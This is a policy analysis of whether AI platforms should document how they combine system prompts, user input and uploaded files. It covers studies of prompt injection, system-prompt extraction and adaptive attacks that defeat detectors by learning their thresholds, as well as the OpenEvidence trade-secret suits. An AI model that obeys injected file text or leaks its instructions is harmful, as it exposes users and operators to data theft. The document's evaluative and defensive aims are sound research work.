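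Security companies have not always been eager to give researchers access to their products. For *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) looked for products that filter what goes into and comes out of a language model. In the summer of 2024 they found 13, and asked the vendors of the nine proprietary ones for a trial or limited access. Four of the nine offered free trials. One of them, Lakera, gave the researchers free access. They tested seven of the 13, including all four open-source products, and said they could not test the rest because vendors did not participate.

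A vendor may ignore a request from two university researchers because it has no process for such requests or no spare staff, rather than because it is hiding a weak product. Either way, its product is missing from the evidence, which may be biased because vendors that expect to do well have more reason to take part. Palit and Woods suggest working with a more influential organisation, such as MITRE, a non-profit that already runs evaluations of security products.

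Their results also show why access alone is not enough. Some vendors had published so little technical documentation that the researchers had to work out from press releases what the products did. They then tested each filter twice, once with only the user's text and once with the application's system prompt in front of it. Adding the system prompt raised the share of malicious prompts that Lakera's filter caught from 50% to 71%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 6% to 14%. With Vigil, an open-source filter, the share caught fell from 52% to 42%. These are old products, and most of the prompts were ones that a user would type, not text hidden in files. But the same filter can evidently perform quite differently depending on how much of the prompt it receives, and someone who buys a finished assistant cannot see how much that is.

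The objection is right about priorities. An evaluator who had to choose should prefer a generous query allowance and a switch that turns off the filter to a page explaining where the file goes. With the switch, the evaluator of the invented product could measure the 12% as well as the 3%, and so learn directly what the filter contributes. Some testers already have this kind of access or better. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Most academic researchers do not have such arrangements.

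But documentation costs much less than access and makes the access more useful. An evaluator who knows that the file arrives as a tool result can spend the whole budget on attacks suited to that position. Without documentation, the evaluator may spend much of the budget working out how the file arrives, or may attribute the filter's success to the model in the report. tairc argues that before testing begins, an institution should have a versioned description of the complete system, including its tools, permissions and filters, even if parts stay confidential.

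A platform that wanted outsiders to check its claims would have to provide some access and some documentation. Evaluators with access but no documentation can find weaknesses but may misjudge their cause. If they have only documentation, they can find contradictions or obvious omissions, such as a file placed in the system role, but cannot measure whether the defences work.

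## Whether documentation would help attackers

Attackers can also read anything a platform publishes for integrators and evaluators. An attacker preparing the company report with the sentence in white text could look up whether the platform keeps hidden text, which markers it puts around a file and what its filter searches for, then adjust the sentence before any user opened the report.

### The case for secrecy

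*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that attackers typically start without knowing the developer's system prompt or how the software processes input, so they first send messages to see how the system reacts. Documentation would let them skip part of this reconnaissance. The paper measures an attack by its chance of success per attempt, *p*. An attacker needs about 1/*p* attempts on average, so if documentation raised *p* from 1% to 2%, the average would fall from 100 attempts to 50.

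Needing 50 fewer attempts matters little to an attacker who can keep trying all day, but it matters more if the platform monitors uploads. Suppose a platform suspends any account after 50 suspicious uploads. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed before the suspension about 40% of the time, and one with a 2% chance about 64% of the time.

Some attacks also depend on guessing the text around the injected instruction. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one that requires the attacker to predict roughly what the user will ask. According to the paper, the attack suits multi-agent systems in which the user prompt is fixed and public.

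Secrecy also gives developers time, which they need because weaknesses in models are slow to repair. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the maker privately and publish once there is a fix. A model's tendency to follow instructions in files has no such fix. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's public policy that model safety issues are not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

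Quick repairs can have side effects too. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) retrained a detector on their own attacks, which use deceptive pop-ups to mislead AI agents that browse the web. For one type of agent, the attacks' success rate fell from 87% to zero. But the detector then flagged 77% of pages with harmless pop-ups, up from 1%. A company whose quick fix has such side effects may prefer not to disclose a weakness until its next model is ready.

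### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument against relying on a secret design comes from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Modern ciphers follow this principle. Their designs are public, and users protect only a random key, which they can replace if it leaks.

Researchers apply the same idea to prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker knows every technical detail of a defence except secret credentials. Nasr and colleagues made a similar assumption when they broke 12 published defences.

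OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, takes a similar view of system prompts. Its 2025 guidance tells developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep access keys and database passwords out of it, according to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026).

Neither Kerckhoffs's principle nor this guidance requires a company to publish anything. A company can design its defences as if attackers knew all about them and still keep the details private as an extra obstacle.

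The principle is also an imperfect fit for AI assistants because they have no real equivalent of the key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, so an attacker who knows the cipher but not the key has no realistic chance of guessing it. The closest equivalent in prompt composition is a random delimiter that the platform generates for each request. An attacker who doesn't know the delimiter can't forge it, but may not need to, because the model may follow an instruction that stays inside the delimiters.

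A study by He and colleagues includes a clearer example. One defence they tested, DataSentinel, checks whether a model still repeats a hidden code after reading untrusted text. They found an injection that passed this check and still got the model to carry out the attacker's task, without the attacker having to learn the code.

The security of an assistant therefore depends largely on how the model learned to behave in training. A company can replace a leaked password in a minute, but may need another round of training to change how a model reacts to a certain style of text. Until then, attackers can keep using any detail that helps them. Kerckhoffs's principle is still good advice for testing defences, but it supports publishing them less strongly than it supports publishing a cipher.

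### How much secrecy survives

Secrecy has little value if attackers can easily get the information anyway. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues reported testing 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They took extraction queries from public collections and sent each query ten times. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 revealed their system prompts, and the share on each platform ranged from 81% to 93.5%.

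The researchers did not have the real prompts, so they asked developers to confirm the leaks where possible. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of ten replies had consistent content and two reviewers agreed. A model that repeatedly generated the same false prompt could have passed this check, but that is unlikely to explain most of a thousand cases.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt. All the leaked prompts described the application's task and rules, so a competitor could copy much of the product. Smaller shares contained material of more direct use to an attacker:

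- details of tools and workflows (5.1%)
- private documents (4.7%)
- the developer's personal details (2.9%)
- access keys and other credentials (1.6%)
- internal rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections (0.8%), mostly on one platform

Hiding a prompt more thoroughly can make a model's answers less useful. Yang and colleagues also compared existing defences on small open-weight models, using a leak score from 1 to 10. On Llama-3.1-8B, four defences that modify the prompt's text left average scores of 5.6 to 7.1. SysVec, which replaces the text with learned numbers, reduced the score to 1.1. However, the model's ordinary answers scored 4.4 out of 10 for usefulness with SysVec, compared with 7.1 to 7.6 with the other four. The researchers' own method protected the prompt about as well as SysVec and reduced usefulness less.

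The newest models may be better at keeping secrets. In November 2026, Serpa and colleagues published a test of 363 models available through OpenRouter. They put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt, told the model to protect it, and had an AI agent, directed by a researcher, try to extract it. The agent succeeded with 296 models, usually with a single message, and failed with 50. The other 17 could not be tested. The 50 included every GPT-6 model in the catalogue, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and Grok 4.7. In the last main phase, the agent held about 2,700 more conversations, mostly with these models, and obtained only one more code.

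That result complicates the claim that every system prompt leaks. But a short code that a model is explicitly told to protect is probably easier to guard than thousands of words that shape every answer. The researchers also counted an attempt as successful only if it produced an exact copy of the code, and they stress that a model that resisted these attempts might not resist others.

People have extracted long prompts from major products. A Greek news report from May 2026, in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, describes an Icelandic hobbyist who persuaded the most popular chatbots to reveal prompts of 2,300 to 27,000 words. Several of the models that resisted in Serpa's test are newer than that report.

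A platform can also check replies before users see them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test of nine configurations on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters off. The system prompt contained three secrets, and an attacking program revised its messages over up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each. The table shows when each defence first had a critical leak, which in practice meant the attacker obtained all three secrets.

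| Defence | First critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | Round 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | Round 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's input | Round 84 |
| Explicit priorities for instructions | Round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the prompt | Round 277 |
| Output filter that blocks text from the system prompt | None |
| All of these together | None |

The last two arrangements, which both include the output filter, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. When the researchers removed the filter from the combined arrangement, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a secret.

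The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence for the filter than it looks, because the filter searches replies for exact text from the prompt and the researchers counted leaks in much the same way. They acknowledge that a reply that reworded or encoded a secret could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends tools like the company's own. Publishing how the filter works could also weaken it, because attackers who knew that it looked only for exact matches would know to ask for a reworded or encoded version, though many would try that anyway.

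All these studies concern the wording of the system prompt, or secrets inside it. An attacker who extracts the wording may also learn part of the assembly procedure, such as the names of tools or a rule that text between certain tags is data. But extraction can reveal only what the model received, so it can't show that the platform discarded the white colour on page 30, dropped the last ten pages or removed a suspicious line. It also can't reliably show whether a marker arrived as a reserved token or as ordinary tokens.

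Attackers can discover some of the assembly procedure by experiment. Anyone with an account can upload a test file and ask whether the assistant sees its hidden text. Finding out which role the platform gives the file is harder, and working out a filter's exact rules is harder still. People often reply that attackers already have the prompts. That is a good argument for publishing the prompts' wording, but a weaker one for publishing the assembly procedure, because much of it may still be secret.

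### What knowledge is worth to an attacker

Only a few experiments have varied what the attacker knows while keeping the rest of the attack the same. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, includes an early one. Its injected message could address the model by name and claim to come from the user, also by name. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 45.8% of the time without either name and 47.7% with both correct. A wrong name for the user reduced the rate to 23.2%, and a wrong name for the model to 23.7%.

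Secrecy would therefore have made attacks less successful when attackers guessed the names wrong, but they could have avoided this by leaving the names out. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeated the test and found that correct names increased success by 4.1%, while wrong guesses reduced it only slightly.

Knowing more about the user's task may not help an attacker much either. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) calculated how well an attacker would do by choosing the best style of injection for each of five kinds of task, such as handling email or files, and found that using one style throughout worked just as well. The study had only four scenarios of each kind, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

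Names and task types are not part of the assembly procedure, so these results may not carry over to markers or filter rules. Studies of attackers who know more usually don't compare them with attackers who know less. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), for example, gives its attacker both the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and everything in the context window. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it cannot show how much seeing the prompt helped the attacker.

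Other studies give the attacker more attempts, with or without more knowledge. He et al. compared fixed injections with attacks that adapt to the target's behaviour. For each defence, they took the success rate of the best attack of each type, then averaged those rates across defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

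The adaptive attacks were black-box, meaning that they used the agent's behaviour as feedback but had no access to the model's internals. Most of the increase therefore probably came from feedback and repetition. Some of it may also have come from the choice of test cases, since the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

In the web-agent study by Zhang and colleagues, the adaptive attacker received a description of the defence and had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each. Its success rate averaged about 92% both against agents that see only screenshots and against agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The fixed attack already averaged 78% and 81% respectively, because most of the defences barely worked.

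The table separates the two kinds of advantage as far as these studies allow. It includes AutoDojo, described earlier, in which the attacker did not know which defence was running.

| Comparison | More knowledge? | More attempts? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, correct names instead of none | Yes | No | 45.8% to 47.7% |
| AutoDojo against the PIGuard filter | No | Yes | 0% to 28% |
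| He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Unclear | Yes | 21.7% to 41.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, agents that also receive page elements | Yes | Yes | 81% to 92% |

These tests use different models and attacks, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared, but they show that repeated attempts can defeat a defence without inside knowledge. To measure how much documentation helps attackers, researchers would have to give it to only some of them and vary the number of attempts within each group.

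One result from the web-agent study suggests that knowing how a filter works can help an attacker greatly. SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, limited the fixed attack's success rate to 16% on one type of agent and 24% on the other. Against the adaptive attacker, the rates rose to 81% and 78%. Nearly all SnapGuard's alarms for the fixed attack came from a single check of the page's visual complexity. The adaptive attacker had a description of the detector and, after each failure, received SnapGuard's report with its measurements. A real attacker would rarely see such a report, but a platform that published exact thresholds would reveal similar information.

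Knowing the message markers can also help an attacker if the software accepts forged ones, a flaw that Zhan and colleagues found, because the attacker has to know the markers to forge them. Once the platform fixes the flaw, knowing them helps much less.

Some defences work fairly well even against attackers who know a great deal. *SecPO* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist injections, then tested it with two attacks that need access to some or all of the model's weights. The attacks succeeded 5.8% and 10.6% of the time. The defence does not seem to depend on the attacker's ignorance, though this is one small model and a stronger attack might do better.

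How much documentation would help an attacker also depends on whether they can practise on the target system. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot and test a poisoned file on it, as Lian and colleagues did, so documentation would mainly save time. An attacker who emails a poisoned CV to a company with an internal hiring assistant may get only one attempt and never see the result. Documentation could partly make up for this by helping the attacker build a similar system to practise on.

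### When prompt code becomes public

Some companies have already published much of the code that assembles their prompts. In 2025, OpenAI and Google released the source code of their command-line coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and Microsoft released the source code of its Copilot Chat extension. Readers can see how the program on the user's computer builds its requests, but not what the company's servers add or filter afterwards. It is unclear whether attacks on these tools became more common or more successful after the releases.

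A little more is known about what people do with leaked prompts. Serpa and colleagues point to public collections that contain the prompts of more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Devin, and details of how the products connect to their tools. These details can help attackers. Yang and colleagues cite a reported vulnerability in Windsurf, another coding assistant, that could let an attacker use the leaked prompt logic to misuse a tool for reading web addresses and steal configuration files. Hiding the prompt might have delayed such an attack, but the tool would still have been poorly protected.

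Public code has helped defenders. Outsiders used published chat templates and tokenizer files to trace Kimi K2's failed tool calls and to find the unsafe handling of message markers. Attackers can read the same files, and an operator who hasn't fixed the flaw is more exposed once the findings are public.

### What would help attackers most

The table ranks what a platform could disclose, starting with what would probably help attackers most. The order is a judgement, because the experiments cover only some of these items.

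| Information | Likely use to attackers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access keys, hidden codes and the random delimiters of a live request | Very high | An attacker can use a key directly, and can forge a delimiter only by knowing it |
| Exact filter rules and thresholds | High | The attacker can design text to pass the filter, as the SnapGuard result suggests |
| Which parts of the input a filter skips | Fairly high | The attacker can aim for the gap, though testing may also reveal it |
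| Tool descriptions and permissions | Moderate | They show what a successful injection could do |
| Fixed message markers | Moderate if the software accepts forged ones, otherwise low | Open-weight models already publish theirs |
| Wording of the system prompt, without secrets or filter rules | Low | Attackers can often extract it |
| Role and position of an uploaded file | Low | The attacker usually cannot change them, but could choose an attack to suit them |
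| Dates of changes | Low | They show when to try again but not what to try |
| Accepted file types and size limits | Very low | Large platforms already document them for developers |

Most of these items would be more useful to an attacker if the target were an internal assistant that outsiders cannot test. For instance, knowing the role of an uploaded file could help someone with only one attempt choose an attack.

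Several of the items that integrators and evaluators need most, such as the role of a file and the dates of changes, are near the bottom. Documenting what filters cover is the hardest case, because it would help both an attacker and an integrator deciding where to put customer reviews.

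## Commercial and legal reasons for keeping system prompts secret

Competitors would also read whatever a platform publishes. A company might spend months refining a system prompt that a rival could copy into its own product a day after publication.

### What a rival could gain

OpenEvidence, an American company whose AI assistant answers doctors' questions, made the commercial case for secrecy when it sued a competitor in February 2025. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) presents the company's system prompt as the result of years of investment and experiment. The company says developers write such prompts after studying the market, users' behaviour and the gaps in rival products, and that the prompts give developers much of their competitive edge. Only the few employees who work on OpenEvidence's prompt can see it.

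A company suing a rival has reason to exaggerate what it could lose, and OpenEvidence exaggerates some of this in its complaint. It claims that the system prompt represents a model's underlying algorithms, but those are in the model's weights and the software around it, which a rival with only the prompt would not have. The rival would also lack the constant supply of new medical research that OpenEvidence says makes it different. The prompt matters more to a company that builds on someone else's model, because a rival can rent the same model and might reproduce much of the product by copying the prompt.

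Prompts can also reveal plans and private information. A prompt might contain instructions for a feature that the company hasn't launched, name a partner it hasn't announced, or include a business customer's price list. Yang and colleagues found private documents in about 5% of the applications that leaked their prompts. A company could handle most of these cases by deleting a few lines or waiting until the launch, so they are a weak reason to withhold the rest of a prompt.

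These reasons apply differently to the three things a platform could disclose:

| Reason for secrecy | Wording of the system prompt | Assembly procedure | Rendered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival could copy the work | Strong for specialised products | Weak for roles and markers, stronger for methods of selecting text | Strong, because it contains the wording |
| It reveals unreleased features | Applies until the launch | Applies only if the description mentions the feature | Applies until the launch |
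| It reveals partners | Applies if the prompt names them | Applies if the description names an outside service | Applies if any part names them |
| It contains customer data | Sometimes | No | Nearly always |

A rival would gain little from learning that a platform puts uploaded files in a tool message between two tags, since researchers have already published such techniques. The method for picking the best passages from a folder of reports may be worth more, because it takes engineering work and affects the quality of the answers. But a platform could keep that method secret and still disclose that it selects passages.

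OpenEvidence's own complaint shows that a company can explain how it combines its system prompt with other input without revealing the prompt. The public filing outlines the process in general terms and illustrates it with an invented template for tracking customers' orders. An integrator or evaluator would need much more detail.

### Trade secrets and copyright

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who misappropriates it. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the defendant's response to OpenEvidence, quotes the relevant definitions. The owner must take "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Misappropriation includes knowingly acquiring a secret that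 someone obtained by improper means, and disclosing or using such a secret without the owner's consent.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has a similar test. The information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. Under the directive, an arrangement of components can be secret even if the components are not. A platform could therefore try to claim its exact procedure for assembling prompts as a trade secret even if each technique in it is public. It would have to show that the procedure has commercial value because it is secret.

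Easy extraction weakens a claim under either law. If a chatbot recites its prompt to anyone who asks, a defendant can argue that the information was readily available and that the owner's precautions were inadequate. Bloomberg Law similarly noted of the OpenEvidence case that a model that easily reveals information may indicate that the information isn't secret. *Trade Secrets Emerge as Path for Cos to Protect AI Works* traces the problem to a system's basic purpose, responding to requests, which people can turn against its owner. Most of the applications that Yang and colleagues tested revealed their prompts, which would help defendants, although the newest models seem to resist extraction better.

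An owner can reply that the requests themselves were improper. American law treats misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product works by studying it. The EU directive allows people to learn a secret by observing or testing a publicly available product, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. It is unclear whether these rules permit a carefully worded question to a chatbot, and the answer may depend on what the user agreed to when opening an account.

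Anthropic could hardly claim the prompts on its website as trade secrets, because they are no longer secret, though it could still try to protect any text it leaves out. Publishing them also doesn't make another company's prompt public. Pathway Medical cited Anthropic's example to argue more narrowly that OpenEvidence had to explain why its own prompt deserved protection when others were public.

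Copyright is less of an obstacle to disclosure. A long and original prompt may be protected by copyright, and publishing it would not end that protection, so the company could still object if a rival copied the text word for word. Copyright does not cover methods or procedures, so a company would not lose copyright protection by explaining how it assembles the model's input.

### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

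OpenEvidence sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical and Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, in a Massachusetts federal court for misappropriation of trade secrets, computer fraud, breach of contract, circumvention of copyright protection and unfair competition. OpenEvidence lets the general public ask its chatbot two questions a week and gives verified healthcare professionals free, unlimited access. It alleged that Mullie opened an account in September 2024 with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida, and that on 9 November he sent the chatbot dozens of messages that tried to obtain its instructions, many disguised as medical questions.

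OpenEvidence accepts that companies test each other's products and compares this to a soft-drink maker tasting a competitor's drink. It considers prompt extraction more like sneaking into the competitor's premises to get the recipe.

In June 2025, Pathway Medical asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the accusations concerned a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot revealed nothing and repeatedly answered that the question was outside its scope. Mullie, a doctor in Canada, had no American identification number and had opened the account under his real name. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's own technical lead had posed as a physician to open a Pathway account.

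Pathway's main legal argument was that the law forbids acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret, but does not forbid trying and failing to acquire one. OpenEvidence had described the attempts in detail, but it alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained any of the prompt, meaning that it suspected this but could not state it as a known fact.

Pathway also objected that OpenEvidence had not identified the secret. OpenEvidence called the prompt a "blueprint" and a "crown jewel" in its complaint but did not show it to the judge, even confidentially. Any company suing to protect a prompt could face the same objection. According to the rulings Pathway cites, the company must describe its secret clearly enough for a lay person to understand and must separate the protectable parts from the rest. That may be difficult if much of the prompt consists of ordinary instructions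 to be accurate and polite.

Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that lawyers and law professors found the trade-secret claim the most interesting part of the case, and Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) describes the suit as perhaps the most closely watched of its kind in Massachusetts. But OpenEvidence dropped it in October 2025, after another competitor, Doximity, had bought Pathway. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), the company kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations in a suit it had filed against Doximity in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that about a week later, the company told a California court it had settled a third suit, against Veracity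 Health.

The Doximity case lasted another year. In November 2025, two of OpenEvidence's rivals accused it of using the courts for a campaign of harassment and defamation (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*). On 15 October 2026, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the judge they had reached a settlement in principle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). Five days later, Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that OpenEvidence and Doximity had settled.

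The three suits are therefore unlikely to produce a final judgment on whether extracting a system prompt can be misappropriation. Even a judgment might have been of little use to independent researchers, because the defendant was a competitor that had allegedly used false credentials and, by its own account, obtained nothing.

### Terms of service and good-faith research

Researchers who test a commercial product usually have to accept its terms of service. The clauses OpenEvidence quotes from its terms forbid users from impersonating anyone, bypassing protective technology, or accessing the service with scripts, bots and similar tools. The company says its terms also prohibit prompt injection, although none of the quoted clauses names it. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 forbade users from reverse engineering its services or trying to discover their underlying components, except where the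 law prohibits this restriction.

These clauses rarely distinguish between researchers and thieves. A ban on automated access may be the biggest practical problem, because an evaluator who needs 300 attempts to get a useful result can't realistically type them all by hand. The evaluator could avoid the ban by using the developer API, but would then be testing a different product.

It is less clear what a company could do to a researcher who broke such terms. Pathway Medical argued that under Massachusetts law a website cannot enforce terms that it never asks visitors to accept. That would seldom help a researcher who had to accept the terms to open an account. Pathway also argued that a company suing for breach of contract must show that the breach harmed it. This would be difficult if the researcher had only checked whether a chatbot followed a harmless instruction in a test file. But the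 company could still close the researcher's account without going to court, which could be enough to end the study.

Someone who breaks a website's terms might also be accused of computer fraud. Pathway cited two rulings in which a federal appeals court interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly. In one, the court found that the Act does not apply to the public parts of websites, and in the other, that breaking a site's terms is not enough for liability. That court covers western states, so its rulings do not bind judges in Massachusetts. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

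The clearest statement in researchers' favour concerns copyright. American law forbids people to circumvent technical locks on copyrighted works, and researchers had asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption to study AI systems. In 2024, the head of the Office concluded that the law does not inhibit such research where it relies on adversarial prompting (messages designed to get past a model's safeguards). Pathway relied on this conclusion in its defence. The conclusion does not release researchers from their contracts or protect them against trade-secret claims.

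A researcher who counts how often an assistant obeys a planted instruction probably faces less legal risk than one who extracts and publishes a system prompt, since trade-secret law covers disclosure as well as acquisition. Permission from the company would remove most of the legal doubt, but a company can refuse permission to researchers it expects to be critical. If the company published how it combines system prompts, user input and documents, researchers would have less reason to probe for that information.

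### Prompts with several owners

A shop's chatbot may run on a plugin that uses a large company's model. The model company may add a hidden message, the plugin maker writes the tool instructions, the shop supplies its returns policy, and the customer types a question that mentions a recent order. The rendered prompt combines these texts, and perhaps nobody has the right to publish it. The plugin maker may have promised the model company confidentiality, the shop may regard its instructions as its own property, and privacy law may protect what the customer wrote.

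The integrator wants the platform to be open with it, but it may also want to hide its own instructions from competitors, and possibly from the platform, which could launch a rival product.

Neumann and colleagues propose recording which organisation changed what, when and why, so that auditors can follow a change through the chain of companies. Each company could record its own part without publishing anyone else's. Companies can also share the assembly procedure more easily than the full text. A plugin maker can disclose that it puts customer reviews in the system role without revealing the shop's instructions. If the model company refuses to document what it adds, the plugin maker can at least note that the record is incomplete at that point.

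### What users want and what companies already publish

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompts, mostly through multiple-choice questions. They showed participants real examples, then asked about the benefits and risks of system prompts and whether, when and in what form people should be able to see them. About 68% definitely wanted some transparency, and another 21% said it depended on the situation, some of whom mentioned medical, legal and financial advice. The complete prompt was the most popular form of disclosure (27%), just ahead of a summary (23%).

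Most participants also accepted some arguments for secrecy. Almost three-quarters thought security was a valid objection to publishing prompts, and more than half thought the same about misuse. They were least concerned about companies' brands and legal liability. One participant agreed that transparency could be a problem for the company, "but that is no concern of mine".

Of the topics they could ask to see, survey participants were least interested in technical instructions about tools and the operating environment (8%, compared with about 20% for rules on compliance and safety). This topic is the closest to the assembly procedure, so the survey gives little sign that the public wants the procedure disclosed.

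The sample was small and English-speaking, and 44% of the participants used AI at least daily. Even if the sample had been random, the 89% who wanted at least some transparency would have a margin of error of about six points. Participants could also say they wanted transparency without giving anything up, so their answers do not show whether people would read a published prompt or choose a product because its maker published one.

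Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts and still compete with companies that don't, which supports the case for disclosure. Anthropic has done so for two years, which suggests that it considers the disadvantages acceptable. But both companies chose what to publish, and Anthropic appears to leave out most of the text about tools. A rival that copied Anthropic's published prompts would still not have Claude, while a small company whose product consists mainly of a prompt and a rented model could lose much more from disclosure.

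The coding agents that OpenAI and Google have released as open source are better evidence about the assembly procedure, because both companies evidently found it acceptable for competitors to read that code. But the companies chose which products to open, so these releases don't show how much it would harm their business to document ChatGPT or the Gemini app as fully.

### Keeping the record accurate

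Writing a description once takes fairly little work, but a platform would have to keep it up to date. Companies may change a prompt several times in a week, as xAI did with Grok's. The log that Neumann and colleagues recommend would include the reason for each change, its expected effects, who approved it and how to reverse it. A company that follows the ETSI standard already has to keep an audit trail, so much of the extra work would be checking each entry for secrets before publishing it. The company could make an urgent change first and publish the entry later.

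Experiments are harder to document because a company may give groups of users different prompts to see which works best, and announcing the versions would reveal to competitors what it is testing. But hiding the experiment misleads evaluators. Suppose half the accounts on the invented product discussed earlier had both defences, with a 3% attack success rate, and half had only the tool role, with a 12% rate. An evaluator who spread the attacks evenly over many accounts would measure about 7.5%, which is not the rate for either version. The platform could warn evaluators that accounts differ, without explaining how, so that evaluators could report results for each account separately.

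Some platforms build a new prompt for each request, adding blocks of text for the tools, memories and files in use. If a platform can include or omit each of ten blocks independently, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible prompts. The platform could document the assembly procedure by listing the ten blocks and the conditions for including each one, which can take less work to publish and read than the full wording of every prompt.

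This works less well if a model writes part of the prompt. Neumann and colleagues describe a proposal in which a model analyses its own performance and adds instructions for itself. The company could not publish those instructions in advance, but it could still document what material the model draws on and which role the instructions get. Evaluators would especially want to know whether that material includes uploaded files, because an instruction hidden in an uploaded report could then end up in the system prompt.

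## What a disclosure standard could contain

Lian and colleagues asked platforms to "expose or document" how they combine system prompts, user input and documents, but did not list what the documentation should contain. Two existing lists are a starting point. The system description that tairc wants before any test also covers the application's instructions, outside data sources and any fixed rules that check an action before it goes ahead. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a group of national cybersecurity agencies, lists what belongs in an inventory of an AI system's components. Neither list includes the order of the pieces in a prompt, the role of an uploaded file or the markers around it.

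### The fields of a disclosure record

The table outlines a record that would cover these points. The fields are a suggestion, not an existing standard, and the last column shows what each one is based on.

| Field | What the platform would state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Which apps, websites and APIs the record describes, and whether all accounts get the same treatment | Chan's point that one model can have several prompts |
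| File conversion | For each file type, whether the model gets text, page images or both, and whether hidden text survives | API documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Truncation and selection | What happens to files that are too long | The same documentation, which gives some limits |
| Order | The sequence of instructions, question and file | Experiments by Laddha and colleagues |
| Roles | The role given to each source | Experiments by Kaya and colleagues |
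| Markers | Whether the platform marks outside text, and whether the marks change with each request | Research on spotlighting |
| Imitated special tokens | Whether text in a file can become a reserved token | Findings by Zhan and colleagues |
| Filters | Where filters run, what they scan and what happens when one triggers | The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's element for security controls |
| Overrides | Whose instructions take priority, and which defaults an integrator can replace | OpenAI's Model Spec and Parikh's tests of hosts |
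| Version and dates | A version number, the date of the last change and the date of the last check | The working group's elements for version and timestamp; the date of the last check is new |

Some of these fields need more than a yes or no. For example, a platform might neutralise forged message markers in a file but not forged tool markers, so it would have to answer for each kind of marker. The field for overrides should also cover defaults that disappear when a customer writes its own system prompt, as one host's seemed to in Parikh's tests.

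Under the G7 group's list, the author of an inventory should mark a version as unknown if the producer gives no version number. This rule is worth copying. A plugin maker knows where it puts customer reviews but may not know what the model company adds to the prompt, and it could mark that part as unknown in its own record.

The working group also distinguishes the author of an inventory from the producer of the component. A researcher could therefore write a record for a platform that publishes none, fill in what tests reveal and mark the rest unknown.

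### A worked example

PaperLamp is an invented assistant that answers questions about uploaded documents. Its public record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Products covered | PaperLamp website and mobile apps, all accounts. The API has its own record. |
| File conversion | PDF: extracted text and an image of each page. Word: text only. Hidden text stays in, without its formatting. |
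| Truncation and selection | Up to 150 pages in full. For longer files, the 40 passages that best match the question, each with its page number. |
| Order | PaperLamp's instructions, earlier conversation, question, file |
| Roles | Instructions: system. Question: user. File: tool result. |
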